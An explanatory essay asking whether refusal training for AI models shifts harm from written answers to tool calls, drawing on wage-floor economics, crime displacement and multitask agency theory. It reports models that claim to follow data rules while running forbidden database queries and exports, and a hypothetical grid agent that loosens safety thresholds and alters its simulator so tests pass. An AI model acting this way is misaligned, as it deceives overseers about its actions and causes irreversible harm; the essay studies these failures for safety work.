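# Whether restricting one output of an AI model shifts behaviour to its other outputs, and the comparison with firms under a wage floor

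## What it would mean for a restricted behaviour to move elsewhere

An AI assistant's outputs include written answers and, where a developer has connected it to other software, actions such as sending a payment, opening a medical record or changing a student's grade. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior Beyond Text* that both the training and the testing deal overwhelmingly with written text.

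Suppose an AI model has a command for making wire transfers, and someone asks it to help move money out of another person's account. The model could refuse in writing and still issue the command. One question is how often this happens. A harder one is whether training the model to refuse in writing made it issue such commands more often, so that the behaviour moved from one output to the other. Economists similarly ask what else a firm changes when a minimum wage law stops it from paying less.

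A model can say one thing and do another within a single exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated workplace software and a set of improper requests. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but at the same time it queried the clinical database and exported a regulatory document, both in ways the test's rules forbade. Similarly, refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a language model controls a robot, according to *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026).

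A *channel* is one kind of output from a model, such as written answers, commands to other software, robot movements, images or code. A *restriction* is any change to a model or product that is meant to reduce a behaviour on one channel.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, known as weights, until the network produces plausible text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months. This produces a *base model*, which has learned a great deal of information but does not consistently decline requests of any kind. In post-training, developers refine the base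 model for use, and most refusal behaviour comes from this stage. The resulting model follows instructions and declines harmful requests, and is called an *aligned model*.

Models can be taught to refuse in more than one way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe in *Second Key Update* as a common approach, people rate the model's outputs and the training favours the kind they rate highly. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three other methods on three models: training on example refusals, on examples that include reasoning for the safety decision, and on preferences between answers. The choice of method changed how the network computed a refusal, even after accounting for the data. A result obtained with one method of refusal training may therefore not hold for another.

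Developers also restrict products without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish training safeguards from deployment safeguards, such as a separate program that detects harmful outputs. Such a filter blocks an answer after the model has produced it, so it changes neither the weights nor what the model would do on channels the filter does not cover. Training, by contrast, changes the weights, which produce the output on every channel.

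### What a tool call is

A *tool call* is a structured command that a model uses to make software do something. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the developer's application sends the model a user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model can call the weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application then runs the code, sends the result back, and receives either a final written answer or further calls. A model can issue a refund in the same way.

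When a model makes a tool call, it generates a short piece of formatted text, and the application uses that text to act on the bank or the database. It is unclear whether a refusal learned in writing also covers tool calls. It might, since the same network generates both. But a model trained to decline by writing an apology has learned to produce a particular kind of sentence, and it may not be producing sentences when it chooses a tool call.

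### The comparison with a wage floor

Economists call any quantity that a firm can adjust, such as wages or employment, a *margin*. *How Do Firms Respond to Minimum Wage Increases?* (Clemens, 2021) lists others, including prices, non-cash benefits, the effort a job demands, the mix of skilled and unskilled staff, and evasion of the law. *A $15 minimum wage changes more than just take-home pay* (Yoe, 2021), a summary of that article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the examples of a restaurant raising its prices and an employer offering less generous health insurance and less training. A wage floor *binds* when it is higher than what the firm would otherwise have paid. A floor of 15 dollars an hour binds on a café that would pay 12, but not on an office whose lowest wage is 30. In the simulated economy of *The effect of minimum wages on employment* (2025), a minimum wage set too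 low to bind had few effects.

A firm that meets a change in demand for its products ordinarily adjusts both pay and staffing. If a wage floor binds, pay can move less, and more of the adjustment falls on employment. *Wage-Setting Constraints and Firm Responses to Demand Shocks* (Bhuller, Delgado-Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this pattern in Portugal, Norway and Colombia. In the comparison, the AI model corresponds to the firm, its output channels to pay and staffing, and a harmful request to the change in demand. A rule against harmful written answers closes one channel, and the response to the request might then come out through another. This can happen only if the rule binds, since a model that already refused every such request in writing has nothing to shift. The comparison's weak point is that a firm in the economists' model has a single aim, profit, which links pay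 and staffing and gives it a reason to adjust one when it cannot adjust the other. Whether anything in a language model links its outputs in this way is an open question that the comparison cannot answer.

### Three possible outcomes

After a restriction on one channel, the behaviour on an unrestricted channel can go up, stay put or go down.

*Displacement* means that the restriction causes the unwanted behaviour to increase on an unrestricted channel. *Non-transfer* means that the restriction reduces the behaviour on the channel it targets and does not change it on the others. *Spread of restraint* means that the restriction also reduces the behaviour on channels it does not target.

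In an invented example, researchers give a model 100 harmful requests in plain chat, then the same 100 with tools available. The model gives a harmful written answer to 40 of the requests in chat and makes a harmful tool call on 20 when it has tools. The developer then trains it to refuse in writing, and harmful written answers fall from 40 to 5. The researchers repeat both tests.

| Invented example | Harmful written answers per 100 requests | Harmful tool calls per 100 requests |
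|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 40 | 20 |
| After, with displacement | 5 | 35 |
| After, with non-transfer | 5 | 20 |
| After, with spread of restraint | 5 | 10 |

Anyone who tested only the written channel would see the same success in all three cases. In the displacement row, written harm fell by 35 and harmful calls rose by 15, so the rise offset only a little under half of the reduction. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how bad each kind of act is, and there is reason to think the tool calls are worse. As Cartagena and Teixeira point out, people can filter or ignore a harmful text, while a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

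Non-transfer is a different problem. The 20 harmful calls per 100 requests in that row occurred at the same rate before the restriction, so a developer who finds them needs to extend the safeguard to tool calls. If the developer finds displacement instead, they have to reconsider the safeguard itself, because strengthening it might make the tool calls worse.

Criminologists have studied a very similar set of outcomes for decades. When police or planners make a crime harder to commit in one place, offenders may go elsewhere, which is displacement in the original sense. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), names two alternatives. Offenders may give up, or the benefits may reach places and offences that the measure never targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd argue that advocates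 of such measures spent so long defending themselves against the charge of displacement that they overlooked diffusion, its "complete reverse". The evidence has since largely supported the advocates. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which writes guidance for police, reports that displacement is the exception, that diffusion is at least as likely, and that when some crime does move, it is usually less than the amount prevented.

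None of those rates applies to language models, where the mechanism is different, but they do warn against assuming displacement because it sounds plausible. Training in particular can affect behaviour far from its target, in either direction. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. Good behaviour might similarly spread from conversation to tool calls.

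### Why one test of the restricted model is not enough

Testing a model only after its refusal training can help determine whether it is safe to deploy, but cannot show what the restriction did. Suppose researchers find 20 harmful tool calls per 100 requests after the training. In the invented example, that figure indicates non-transfer only because the rate was also 20 beforehand. If the earlier rate had been 5, harmful calls would have quadrupled, and if it had been 45, they would have fallen by more than half.

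Comparing the two channels after the restriction gives limited evidence of whether behaviour moved, because a restriction that works on one channel and does nothing to the other will also create a gap between them. In the non-transfer row, written harm is 5 and harmful tool calls are 20, a gap of 15, even though no behaviour moved.

The most natural experiment on the subject has this difficulty, because it has no measurement from before the models learned to refuse. Gupta and colleagues gave five openly available models *matched requests*, versions of one request with the same intent, for plain chat and for a setting with tools. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. The researchers then measured *conditioned divergence*, the share of the requests refused in chat for which a model made an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Under ordinary prompting, this ranged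 from about 10% in Command-R-7B to 52% in Qwen3-14B. These large failures show that a written refusal is a poor guarantee of what a model will do. But without an earlier measurement, Qwen3-14B's 52% could be a rise from, say, 30%, which would be displacement, or a fall from 80%, which would be spread of restraint. The title's phrase "refusal transfer failure" is a reasonable description of the gap between chat and tool use, but not of a change over time.

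A before-and-after design can show whether restricting one output increases or reduces harmful behaviour in another. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured models' rates of harmful tool calls before and after further training on plain written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. In the three models that kept their normal use of tools on harmless requests, the rate of harmful calls fell by between 20 and 62 percentage points. Restraint therefore spread from text to tool calls in these models, although they treat the study as a pilot, with one training run per model and a single tool that only fetches web pages. Normal tool use is a necessary condition because a model that stops calling tools for any purpose will also make fewer harmful calls without having learned restraint.

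Nawal and colleagues show why both channels have to be measured. Before any of this extra training, Mistral-7B looked the safest of their seven models when they counted only harmful answers that followed a tool call, which it gave to 7.8% of requests. But it rarely used the tool, and instead answered from what it had learned in training. When they counted those answers as well, the figure rose to 67.2%, the third worst of the seven.

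### When the user does the moving

So far the request has stayed fixed and only the model's response has varied, but outside the laboratory people react to refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can sometimes still get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A user who gets a refusal in a chat window can also take the same request to a product with tools.

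When users who are refused on one channel take their requests to another, the amount of harm on the second channel can rise without any change in the model. In the non-transfer row, the model makes 20 harmful tool calls per 100 harmful requests both before and after the restriction. If the version with tools received 100 such requests a week before the restriction, and users refused by the chat version then bring it another 400, harmful calls rise from 20 a week to 100, entirely because of the added requests.

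A shift in the model and a shift in its users call for different evidence and different remedies. An experiment with matched requests holds constant what users ask, so it can detect a change in the model but not in the users. Counts from a deployed product combine the two, unless the company also knows how many harmful requests arrived on each channel. If the model has shifted, the developer has to examine the training. If users have moved to another product, the training may be adequate for what it covers, and the gap is in what that product allows.

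The two comparisons from outside AI also divide along this line. In the wage-floor case, the constrained firm itself adjusts, which corresponds to a shift by the model. In the crime case, the lock stays the same and the burglar moves to another street. A filter on written answers is closer to the lock. Because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, if harmful tool calls rose after a company installed one, the first explanation to consider would be a change in what users do, or else the model reacting to the block within a conversation, for instance by trying a tool after the filter has stopped its written answer.

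## What firms do when a wage floor binds

Bhuller and colleagues assume that workers have their own reasons for preferring one employer to another. A firm that pays slightly less than its rivals therefore loses only some of its staff, and a firm that wants more staff has to pay more. This is more realistic than the simplest textbook model, in which a firm can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage and nobody below it. A firm that has to pay more to hire more has what economists call *monopsony* power. It decides both what to pay and how many people to employ, and a wage floor limits what it can do about pay.

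### The model

The model begins with labour supply, the number of people willing to work for a given firm. In slightly simplified form:

H(W) = A × (W / M)^η

Here W is the firm's pay, M is an index of pay across the market, and A is whatever else makes the firm attractive. The exponent η is the *elasticity* of labour supply, the percentage rise in the number of willing workers when the firm raises its pay by 1%. If η is 4, a firm that pays 1% more attracts about 4% more workers.

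The firm's profit is its revenue minus its wage bill:

profit = Φ × f(L) − W × L

L is the number of workers the firm employs, and f(L) is what they produce, with each additional worker adding less than the one before. Φ is productivity. A rise in Φ has the same effect in the model as a rise in demand for the firm's product, because both increase the revenue each worker brings in. The firm chooses the wage W and the number of workers L that maximize profit, but it cannot employ more people than are willing to work there or pay less than the floor.

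Since everyone in the firm earns the same wage, the firm has to raise pay for all its existing staff to attract one more person. Without a floor, it stops hiring when the revenue from another worker only just covers that worker's wage plus everyone else's raise. Pay is therefore a fraction η/(η + 1) of the revenue that the last worker brings in, or 80% when η is 4.

The effect of a wage floor on a firm depends on how productive the firm is. The most productive firms would have paid more than the floor anyway, so they are *unconstrained*.

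Without the floor, a firm of medium productivity would pay less than the floor wage. The floor raises its pay, which attracts more workers, and the firm hires all of them because each still brings in more than the floor wage. It would hire even more people at that wage, but no one else is willing to work there, so Bhuller and colleagues call it *supply-constrained*.

The least productive firms also pay exactly the floor, but more people want to work for them than they want to employ. These firms are *demand-constrained*. They hire until one more worker would bring in no more than the floor wage, and they turn away the remaining applicants.

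Two levels of productivity mark the boundaries. If f′(L) is the extra output from one more worker in a firm that already employs L, then:

lower threshold = floor / f′(H(floor))

upper threshold = floor / [η/(η + 1) × f′(H(floor))]

At the lower threshold, the last person willing to work for the floor wage brings in revenue equal to that wage, so the firm wants exactly as many workers as are available at that wage. At the upper threshold, the firm would pay the floor wage even without the requirement.

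### A worked example

Suppose that L hundred people are willing to work for a firm that pays a wage of W, where L = W. The firm's revenue is Φ√L, and the government sets a wage floor of 4.

Without the floor, profit is Φ√W − W², which is largest when W = (Φ/4)^(2/3). With the floor, a firm paying 4 wants to hire until the revenue from one more unit of labour, Φ/(2√L), falls to 4, which happens at L = (Φ/8)². But only 4 units of labour are available at a wage of 4. The firm reaches that limit at the lower threshold, Φ = 16. At the upper threshold, Φ = 32, the firm would pay 4 even without the floor.

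| Productivity Φ | Pay and employment without the floor (equal in this example) | Pay with the floor | Employment with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.59 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 4 | 1.56 |
| 24 | 3.30 | 4 | 4 |
| 26 | 3.48 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |

If a demand-constrained firm's productivity rises from 8 to 10, it would raise both pay and employment by 16% without the floor. With the floor, its pay stays at 4 and its employment grows by 56%, from 1 to 1.56. A firm without a floor has to raise wages as it expands, which limits how many people it hires. Under the floor, the firm has been turning away people willing to work for 4, so it can hire them without paying anyone more. If productivity then falls back from 10 to 8, employment drops by 36% with the floor and by only 14% without it.

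A supply-constrained firm behaves differently. At a productivity of 24, the floor raises employment from 3.30 to 4. Another unit of labour would bring in 6, more than the wage of 4, but the firm does not hire it because attracting more workers means paying everyone more, which brings the full cost of the extra unit to 8. If productivity then rises to 26, the extra unit would bring in 6.5, still less than 8, so pay and employment stay the same. Revenue rises from 48 to 52 while the wage bill stays at 16. The owners keep the extra 4 as profit, a change that data on pay and staffing alone would not show.

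The example also shows that a wage floor's effect on the number of jobs depends on Φ. Employment is lower than without a floor when Φ is below about 11.3, higher from there up to 32, and unchanged above 32.

### Evidence from Portugal, Norway and Colombia

To test the model, Bhuller and colleagues needed firms whose demand had changed for reasons unrelated to the supply of workers. They used *value added*, a firm's revenue minus what it spends on materials and other bought-in inputs. Each year, they compared firms whose value added had grown by more than their industry's median with firms whose value added had grown by less, and followed both groups for several years before and after. The two groups had been on similar paths beforehand, which makes it more plausible that the change in demand caused the later differences. The data cover about 77,000 firms in Portugal, 64,000 in Norway and,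 for manufacturing only, 10,000 in Colombia. In Portugal and Norway, the researchers measured the pay of people who stayed with the firm throughout, so that a change in who worked there would not look like a raise.

Across all firms, a 1% rise in value added raised pay by 0.090% in Portugal, 0.192% in Norway and 0.072% in Colombia. Norway has no national minimum wage, and collective agreements there cover only about half of private-sector workers. This may help explain why pay responded most in Norway, but the three countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

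Comparing firms within each country is more useful. No dataset records which firms a wage floor binds, so Bhuller and colleagues used approximations. In Portugal and Colombia, they counted a firm as constrained if its average pay was close to the minimum wage, for instance within 15% of it. In Norway, they counted a firm as constrained if it was under a collective agreement.

| | Pay rise per 1% of value added, constrained firms | The same, unconstrained firms | Employment response to the shock, constrained firms | The same, unconstrained firms |
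|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.148 | 0.160 |
| Norway | 0.140 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| Colombia | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.129 |

The employment responses are in logarithms, so 0.148 means employment rose by about 16%. The pay response was 34% to 48% smaller in constrained firms than in unconstrained ones. In the pure wage-floor model, constrained firms would have had no pay response. Bhuller and colleagues attribute the remaining response to their imperfect measure of which firms are constrained. When they narrowed the definition to firms closer to the minimum wage in Portugal and Colombia, the pay response shrank further.

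The employment columns give weaker support to the idea that firms adjust employment more when they can't adjust pay. Only in Norway did constrained firms adjust employment more than unconstrained firms. In Portugal and Colombia they adjusted it slightly less, though the Colombian estimates are too noisy to tell the two groups apart. Relative to pay, employment responded 33% to 75% more in constrained firms across the three countries, but outside Norway this is entirely because pay moved less. In a language model, the equivalent of the pattern outside Norway would be non-transfer, where the restricted output responds less and the open one behaves roughly as it would have anyway.

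This is consistent with the model, in which some constrained firms can adjust employment sharply while others, like the firm at 24 in the worked example, do not adjust it at all. The average response depends on the mix of firms, which no one can observe directly. Still, the claim that firms under a wage floor adjust employment *instead of* pay needs some care, because the evidence that pay responds less is strong, but the evidence that employment responds more comes from only one of the three countries.

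Norway is also the country where the constraint is least like a minimum wage, because many firms with a collective agreement there also negotiate with a local union, which can claim a share of what each worker brings in. Bhuller and colleagues extend the model to this case by making the lowest permissible wage a weighted average of the floor and the firm's revenue per worker, with more weight on revenue where the union is stronger. A strong union makes a firm more likely to be demand-constrained. Consistent with this, among firms with a collective agreement, a 1% rise in value added raised pay by 0.112% where union membership was high and by 0.170% where it was low.

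A second test used a different source of demand shocks, the changes in world demand for firms' exports after the 2007–2009 recession. The difference between constrained and unconstrained firms was similar in Norway, but the estimates for Portugal were too imprecise to add much evidence.

### Firms that became constrained

Firms that pay close to the minimum wage differ from other firms in many other ways. In Portugal and Colombia they are smaller and less productive, and such firms might share less of a windfall with their staff whatever the minimum wage law. A stronger test is to track the same firms as the minimum wage begins to bind.

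Portugal's government had frozen the minimum wage for several years, then raised it from 505 euros a month in 2014 to 530 in 2016 and 557 in 2017. Bhuller and colleagues sorted about 53,000 firms into five groups by what they paid in 2015. The first group paid the existing minimum. The second paid more than that but less than the 2016 minimum, and the third paid between the 2016 and 2017 minimums. The fourth paid just over the 2017 minimum, and the fifth paid well above it. Within each group, the researchers compared firms that had a good year in 2016 with firms that did not. Because both faced the same increase in the minimum wage, the comparison removes its direct effect and leaves the response to demand.

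Pay responded less to changes in a firm's value added where the wage floor bound more tightly. By 2017, a 1% rise in value added had raised pay by 0.02% in firms already at the minimum, 0.03% in firms reached by the 2016 increase, 0.06% in firms reached by the 2017 increase, 0.10% in firms just above the floor and 0.11% in the rest. The theory predicts this pattern, and similar firms whose pay differs by a few euros are a better comparison than firms at opposite ends of the pay scale. However, the estimates for the newly constrained groups are imprecise. The 95% interval for firms reached by the 2016 increase is −0.01% to 0.08%, which overlaps with the interval of 0.06% to 0.15% for firms just above the floor.

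Employment rose by about the same amount in all five groups. This is the cleanest test of what a new constraint does. The floor limited how much pay changed, with no detectable increase in how much employment responded.

These results all concern how firms respond to a change in demand when a wage floor is already in place. They do not show that introducing or raising a floor destroys jobs. Bhuller and colleagues studied that question separately, using firms that had no demand shock. In firms already at the Portuguese minimum, the increase in the minimum wage raised hourly pay by 1.7% and had no measurable effect on employment.

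### Firms that could cut pay and laid people off instead

When demand falls and a firm lays people off but leaves wages unchanged, something may have prevented it from cutting pay. For *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages*, Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues (2025) asked employers about this directly. In the summer of 2021, they surveyed Danish private firms about what the firms had done during the pandemic in 2020, and linked 3,013 usable responses to government records.

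More firms made permanent layoffs (18%) than cut wages (8%). Wage floors do not seem to explain the difference, because 7% of the firms subject to them cut wages, compared with 8% of the firms that were not. Wage cuts were more common among firms that had lost revenue. Of these firms, 15% cut wages, and 29% reduced wages, bonuses or other benefits.

Among the firms that had lost revenue but left base pay alone, the most common reason was morale, which 73% mentioned, and 64% thought that employees would quit. Most did not agree that a cut would have been illegal or that unions stood in the way. Among the firms that had laid people off and answered the question, 73% said that a wage reduction would not have saved the jobs, and the same proportion said that layoffs gave them better control over who left. It helps explain this second answer that a layoff affects only the people who go, while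 a typical wage cut affects much of the staff. In more than half of the firms that cut wages, the cut affected over 60% of employees, presumably including those the firm most wanted to keep.

A quarter of the firms that explained their layoffs said that all the layoffs would have happened within two years even without the crisis, and many mentioned reorganisation or poor performance. In a revised abstract, Bertheau and colleagues estimate that pay cuts could have replaced at most 23% of layoff activity, even in principle. Firms in distress also tended to both cut pay and lay off workers, which one would not expect if they were substituting one for the other.

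Managers' accounts of their own decisions deserve some scepticism, especially when only about 12% of the firms invited took part. A manager may prefer to remember a layoff as unavoidable. The government was also subsidising furloughs at the time, which gave firms an option they would not have in an ordinary recession. However, payroll data separately support the claim that Danish firms were able to cut pay. Among salaried staff who stayed in the same job, 18.3% had their base hourly pay reduced between 2019 and 2020, and 13.3% had it reduced the year before.

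Richard Lester surveyed American executives in the 1940s and found that they overwhelmingly said demand for their products determined how many people they employed. They rarely named wages, according to *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, a review of the field by Dube and Lindner (2024).

Steady pay alongside falling employment is therefore weak evidence that anything restricts pay, because the same pattern appears when firms are free to cut wages but choose not to. The layoffs could even cause the steady pay, as they do in the model in *Endogenous Wage Rigidity and Layoffs* (Zaloilo, 2025). Firms in that model respond to a bad year by dismissing the workers who suit them least and protecting the wages of those who remain. To learn what a floor does, a researcher needs to compare firms under it with similar firms without one, or with the same firms before it applied to them, as in the Portuguese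 test.

### What absorbs the cost of a higher floor

The theory that most clearly predicts job losses from a higher minimum wage is the competitive model, in which firms have no power over pay. Dube and Lindner give its central formula. For each 1% that the wage of low-paid workers rises, their employment changes by this percentage:

−(1 − s) × σ − s × d

Here s is labour's share of the cost of production, σ measures how easily a firm can replace workers with machines, and d measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. The first term covers the replacement of workers with machines, and the second covers the sales a firm loses when it passes the cost on to customers. With invented values of 0.3 for s, 0.5 for σ and 1 for d, the result is −0.65, so a 10% rise in wages would reduce employment by 6.5%. The formula cannot give a positive number, whatever the values.

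Many studies find no loss of jobs after a minimum wage increase. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum wage effects and monopsony explanations*, name the two most common explanations. One is that employers had used monopsony power to hold pay below the competitive level, so a higher floor reduces their surplus without giving them a reason to cut jobs. The other is that firms raise prices to cover the cost. More sceptical explanations include that the increases economists study are too small to show an effect, that inflation soon erodes them, or that researchers stop measuring before firms have had time to buy machines.

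All of these explanations involve something other than the number of jobs, such as profits, prices or equipment. Clemens also lists the balance between labour and capital as a margin. In a later chapter, he discusses fringe benefits, noting first that a minimum wage covers only the cash part of what an employer provides. Suppose a café pays 12 dollars an hour and spends another 3 on health insurance and free meals. If the floor rises to 14, the café can cut the benefits to 1 dollar and still spend 15 dollars an hour, so employment need not change. An economist who measured only wages would record a raise of 2 dollars, but workers who valued the lost benefits at their cost would be no better off, and those who valued them more would be worse off.

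*Minimum Wage Channels of Adjustment* (Hirsch, Kaufman and Zelenska, 2015) covers an unusually wide range of these margins. It uses payroll records from 81 fast-food restaurants in Georgia and Alabama during the three federal increases of 2007 to 2009, which raised the minimum wage from $5.15 to $7.25. The increases cost some restaurants more than others because their existing pay differed, so the researchers could test whether those whose costs rose most cut the most jobs or hours. They found no significant effect on either. Instead, the restaurants raised prices, accepted lower profits, expected more of their staff and gave smaller raises to people who earned just above the minimum. They also saved some money from lower staff turnover. The findings may not hold for employers in general, since the sample covers one industry, and a sample this small might miss a modest fall in employment.

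Hungary nearly doubled its minimum wage over 2001 and 2002, a far larger increase than those in most American studies. In *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?* (2019), Harasztosi and Lindner compared firms with many low-paid workers to firms with few. They estimated an employment elasticity of −0.18, so job losses were small given the size of the increase, even four years later. Consumers paid about 75% of the cost through higher prices, and firms' owners paid the other 25% out of profits. Firms also replaced some workers with equipment.

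Dube and Lindner consider the evidence on some margins to be at an early stage, but find it relatively clear on two: firms pass much of the cost on in prices, and higher minimum wages tend to raise productivity. They also conclude that studying employment and wages alone does not capture how firms, workers and markets respond. In the Hungarian case, for example, an economist with only employment figures would have reported a small response to a very large increase in the minimum wage, and could not have known that customers were paying most of the cost.

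Harasztosi and Lindner also found that job losses were greater in industries where firms had difficulty raising prices. Exporters, for example, compete with foreign producers whose wage costs have not risen, so more of the cost fell on employment. How much restricting one margin affects another therefore depends on which other margins can still be adjusted. A researcher who measures only two margins may find a different effect in each industry and be unable to tell why.

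## Why a model might, or might not, behave like a constrained firm

A firm under a wage floor adjusts its staffing because it is still pursuing profit. Bhuller and colleagues' model relies on four conditions. The firm has an objective, which is profit. Customers still pay for what it makes, so it can still gain by pursuing that objective under the floor. It can adjust its number of staff, as well as wages, to serve the same objective. And whenever demand changes, it decides again how many people to employ given the floor.

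Even profit-maximising firms do not always shift to the second margin. Bassier and Budlender (2025), in *When do employers share?*, used South African records to study firms with monopsony power and a binding minimum wage. When these firms became more productive, their revenue rose but pay and employment did not, and the owners kept the gain. The supply-constrained firm in the worked example is in the same position.

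### Fixed weights and fresh choices

Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that a filter on a model's outputs exerts no selection on the model, since it leaves the weights unchanged. A café owner facing a new wage floor redoes the sums, but nothing equivalent happens in the filtered model.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, stop the training early and deploy the systems with fixed weights. A system deployed this way is not explicitly optimising an objective, but some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe.

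A model's behaviour can vary with its input even if its weights don't change. A chess program with fixed weights plays a different move when the position changes, and a model may respond differently once the conversation includes a notice that a filter has blocked its answer. In a task with many steps, the model can then do something like choosing again, without any learning.

Refusal training changes the weights in many small updates. How closely these updates resemble a firm's choices depends on what the training rewards. Marklund and colleagues call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and *deontological* if it scores the actions themselves. Training a model to imitate example refusals is deontological because it scores the words of the reply. Whether the money left the account does not affect the score, so a tool call that moved the money would not raise it.

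Outcome-based training can continue to reward a result after one way of achieving it is penalised. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent for an electricity grid that earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. If the developer penalised only changes to the thresholds, the agent would still earn reward for reducing outages by any other means.

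| Condition | Firm under a wage floor | Training that rewards outcomes | Training on example refusals | Deployed model behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An objective | Profit | The reward | Matching the examples | None that it explicitly optimises |
| A payoff that survives the constraint | Revenue from sales | Yes, if the outcome still earns reward | No | Only if the model acts as if it had a goal |
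| A second margin | Staffing | Any other route open during training | None, if the examples contain only text | Tools, if the product has them |
| A fresh choice | When demand changes | At each update of the weights | At each update of the weights | Only within a conversation or task |

### When one task draws effort from another

The economic theory closest to this problem concerns employees with several duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

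In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The tasks pay α₁ and α₂ per unit of effort. The worker puts more effort into each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays:

α₁ = ∂C/∂t₁ and α₂ = ∂C/∂t₂

How a pay cut for one task affects the other depends on how the two interact in the cost function. If more effort on one task makes the other more costly, as when both compete for the same hours, the tasks are *substitutes* and the cross-derivative C₁₂ is positive. If it makes the other less costly, they are *complements* and C₁₂ is negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these dependencies to the way limits on what an AI system can produce link different dimensions of its output.

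In an invented example, the cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c × t₁t₂, so C₁₂ equals c. Both tasks pay 12 until the employer cuts the pay for task 1 to 9.

| Interaction between the tasks | Effort on each task before | Effort on task 1 after | Effort on task 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (c = 0.5) | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Independent (c = 0) | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Complements (c = −0.5) | 24 | 20 | 22 |

If task 1 stands for harmful written answers and task 2 for harmful tool calls, the cut in pay corresponds to a penalty on those answers. The rows show, in order, harmful tool calls increasing (displacement), staying the same (non-transfer) and decreasing (spread of restraint). Whether displacement occurs therefore depends on the sign of c, which the theory does not determine for a language model.

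For much of their article, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker can move attention freely between tasks and that the worker's cost depends only on total attention. The tasks are therefore substitutes by assumption. This is reasonable for a teacher with a fixed number of lessons, but harder to defend for refusals, because declining a request in writing uses up nothing the model needs to decline a tool call.

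Even with this assumption, displacement is not automatic. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employer who can ban personal activities at work, such as phone calls. The job pays a constant rate per hour, while each personal activity becomes less rewarding the longer it lasts. The worker therefore spends time on each activity until another hour of it is worth no more than an hour of the job. Suppose someone works for six hours, makes calls for one and shops online for one. If the employer bans calls, the rate of pay and the appeal of shopping don't change, so the worker still shops for one hour and now works for seven.

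All the freed time goes to the main job because its hourly rate does not fall as the hours increase. The equivalent for a language model would be an acceptable response that earns as much reward as the forbidden one, such as a safe answer to the legitimate part of a request. If training provides such a response, the model may give it instead of the harmful written answer, and harmful tool calls need not rise. It therefore matters what a developer rewards as well as what it penalises.

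### Optimising an incomplete objective

Incomplete contracts are agreements that cannot specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to the reward functions that AI designers write, which also capture only part of what the designers want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only a smaller number, J, of them. Resources are limited, so increasing some attributes can require reducing others.

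They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would improve the system's score, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100. If no score can fall below zero, the total value is highest, at 20, when each score is 5. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

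The theorem could apply to a model whose training objective covers written harm but not tool calls. However, it assumes that improving one attribute always uses resources that another could have used, and that the system eventually gets as close as possible to the maximum of its objective. Real training often stops well short of that, and Marklund and colleagues note that developers also commonly penalise a language model for moving far from its pretrained version.

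Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, and the developer's tests cover only some of them. The agent puts less effort into the untested dimensions than the developer would want. Wang and Huang argue that tools make this worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own test. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who runs three tests per tool would cover at most 55% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 6% with 100.

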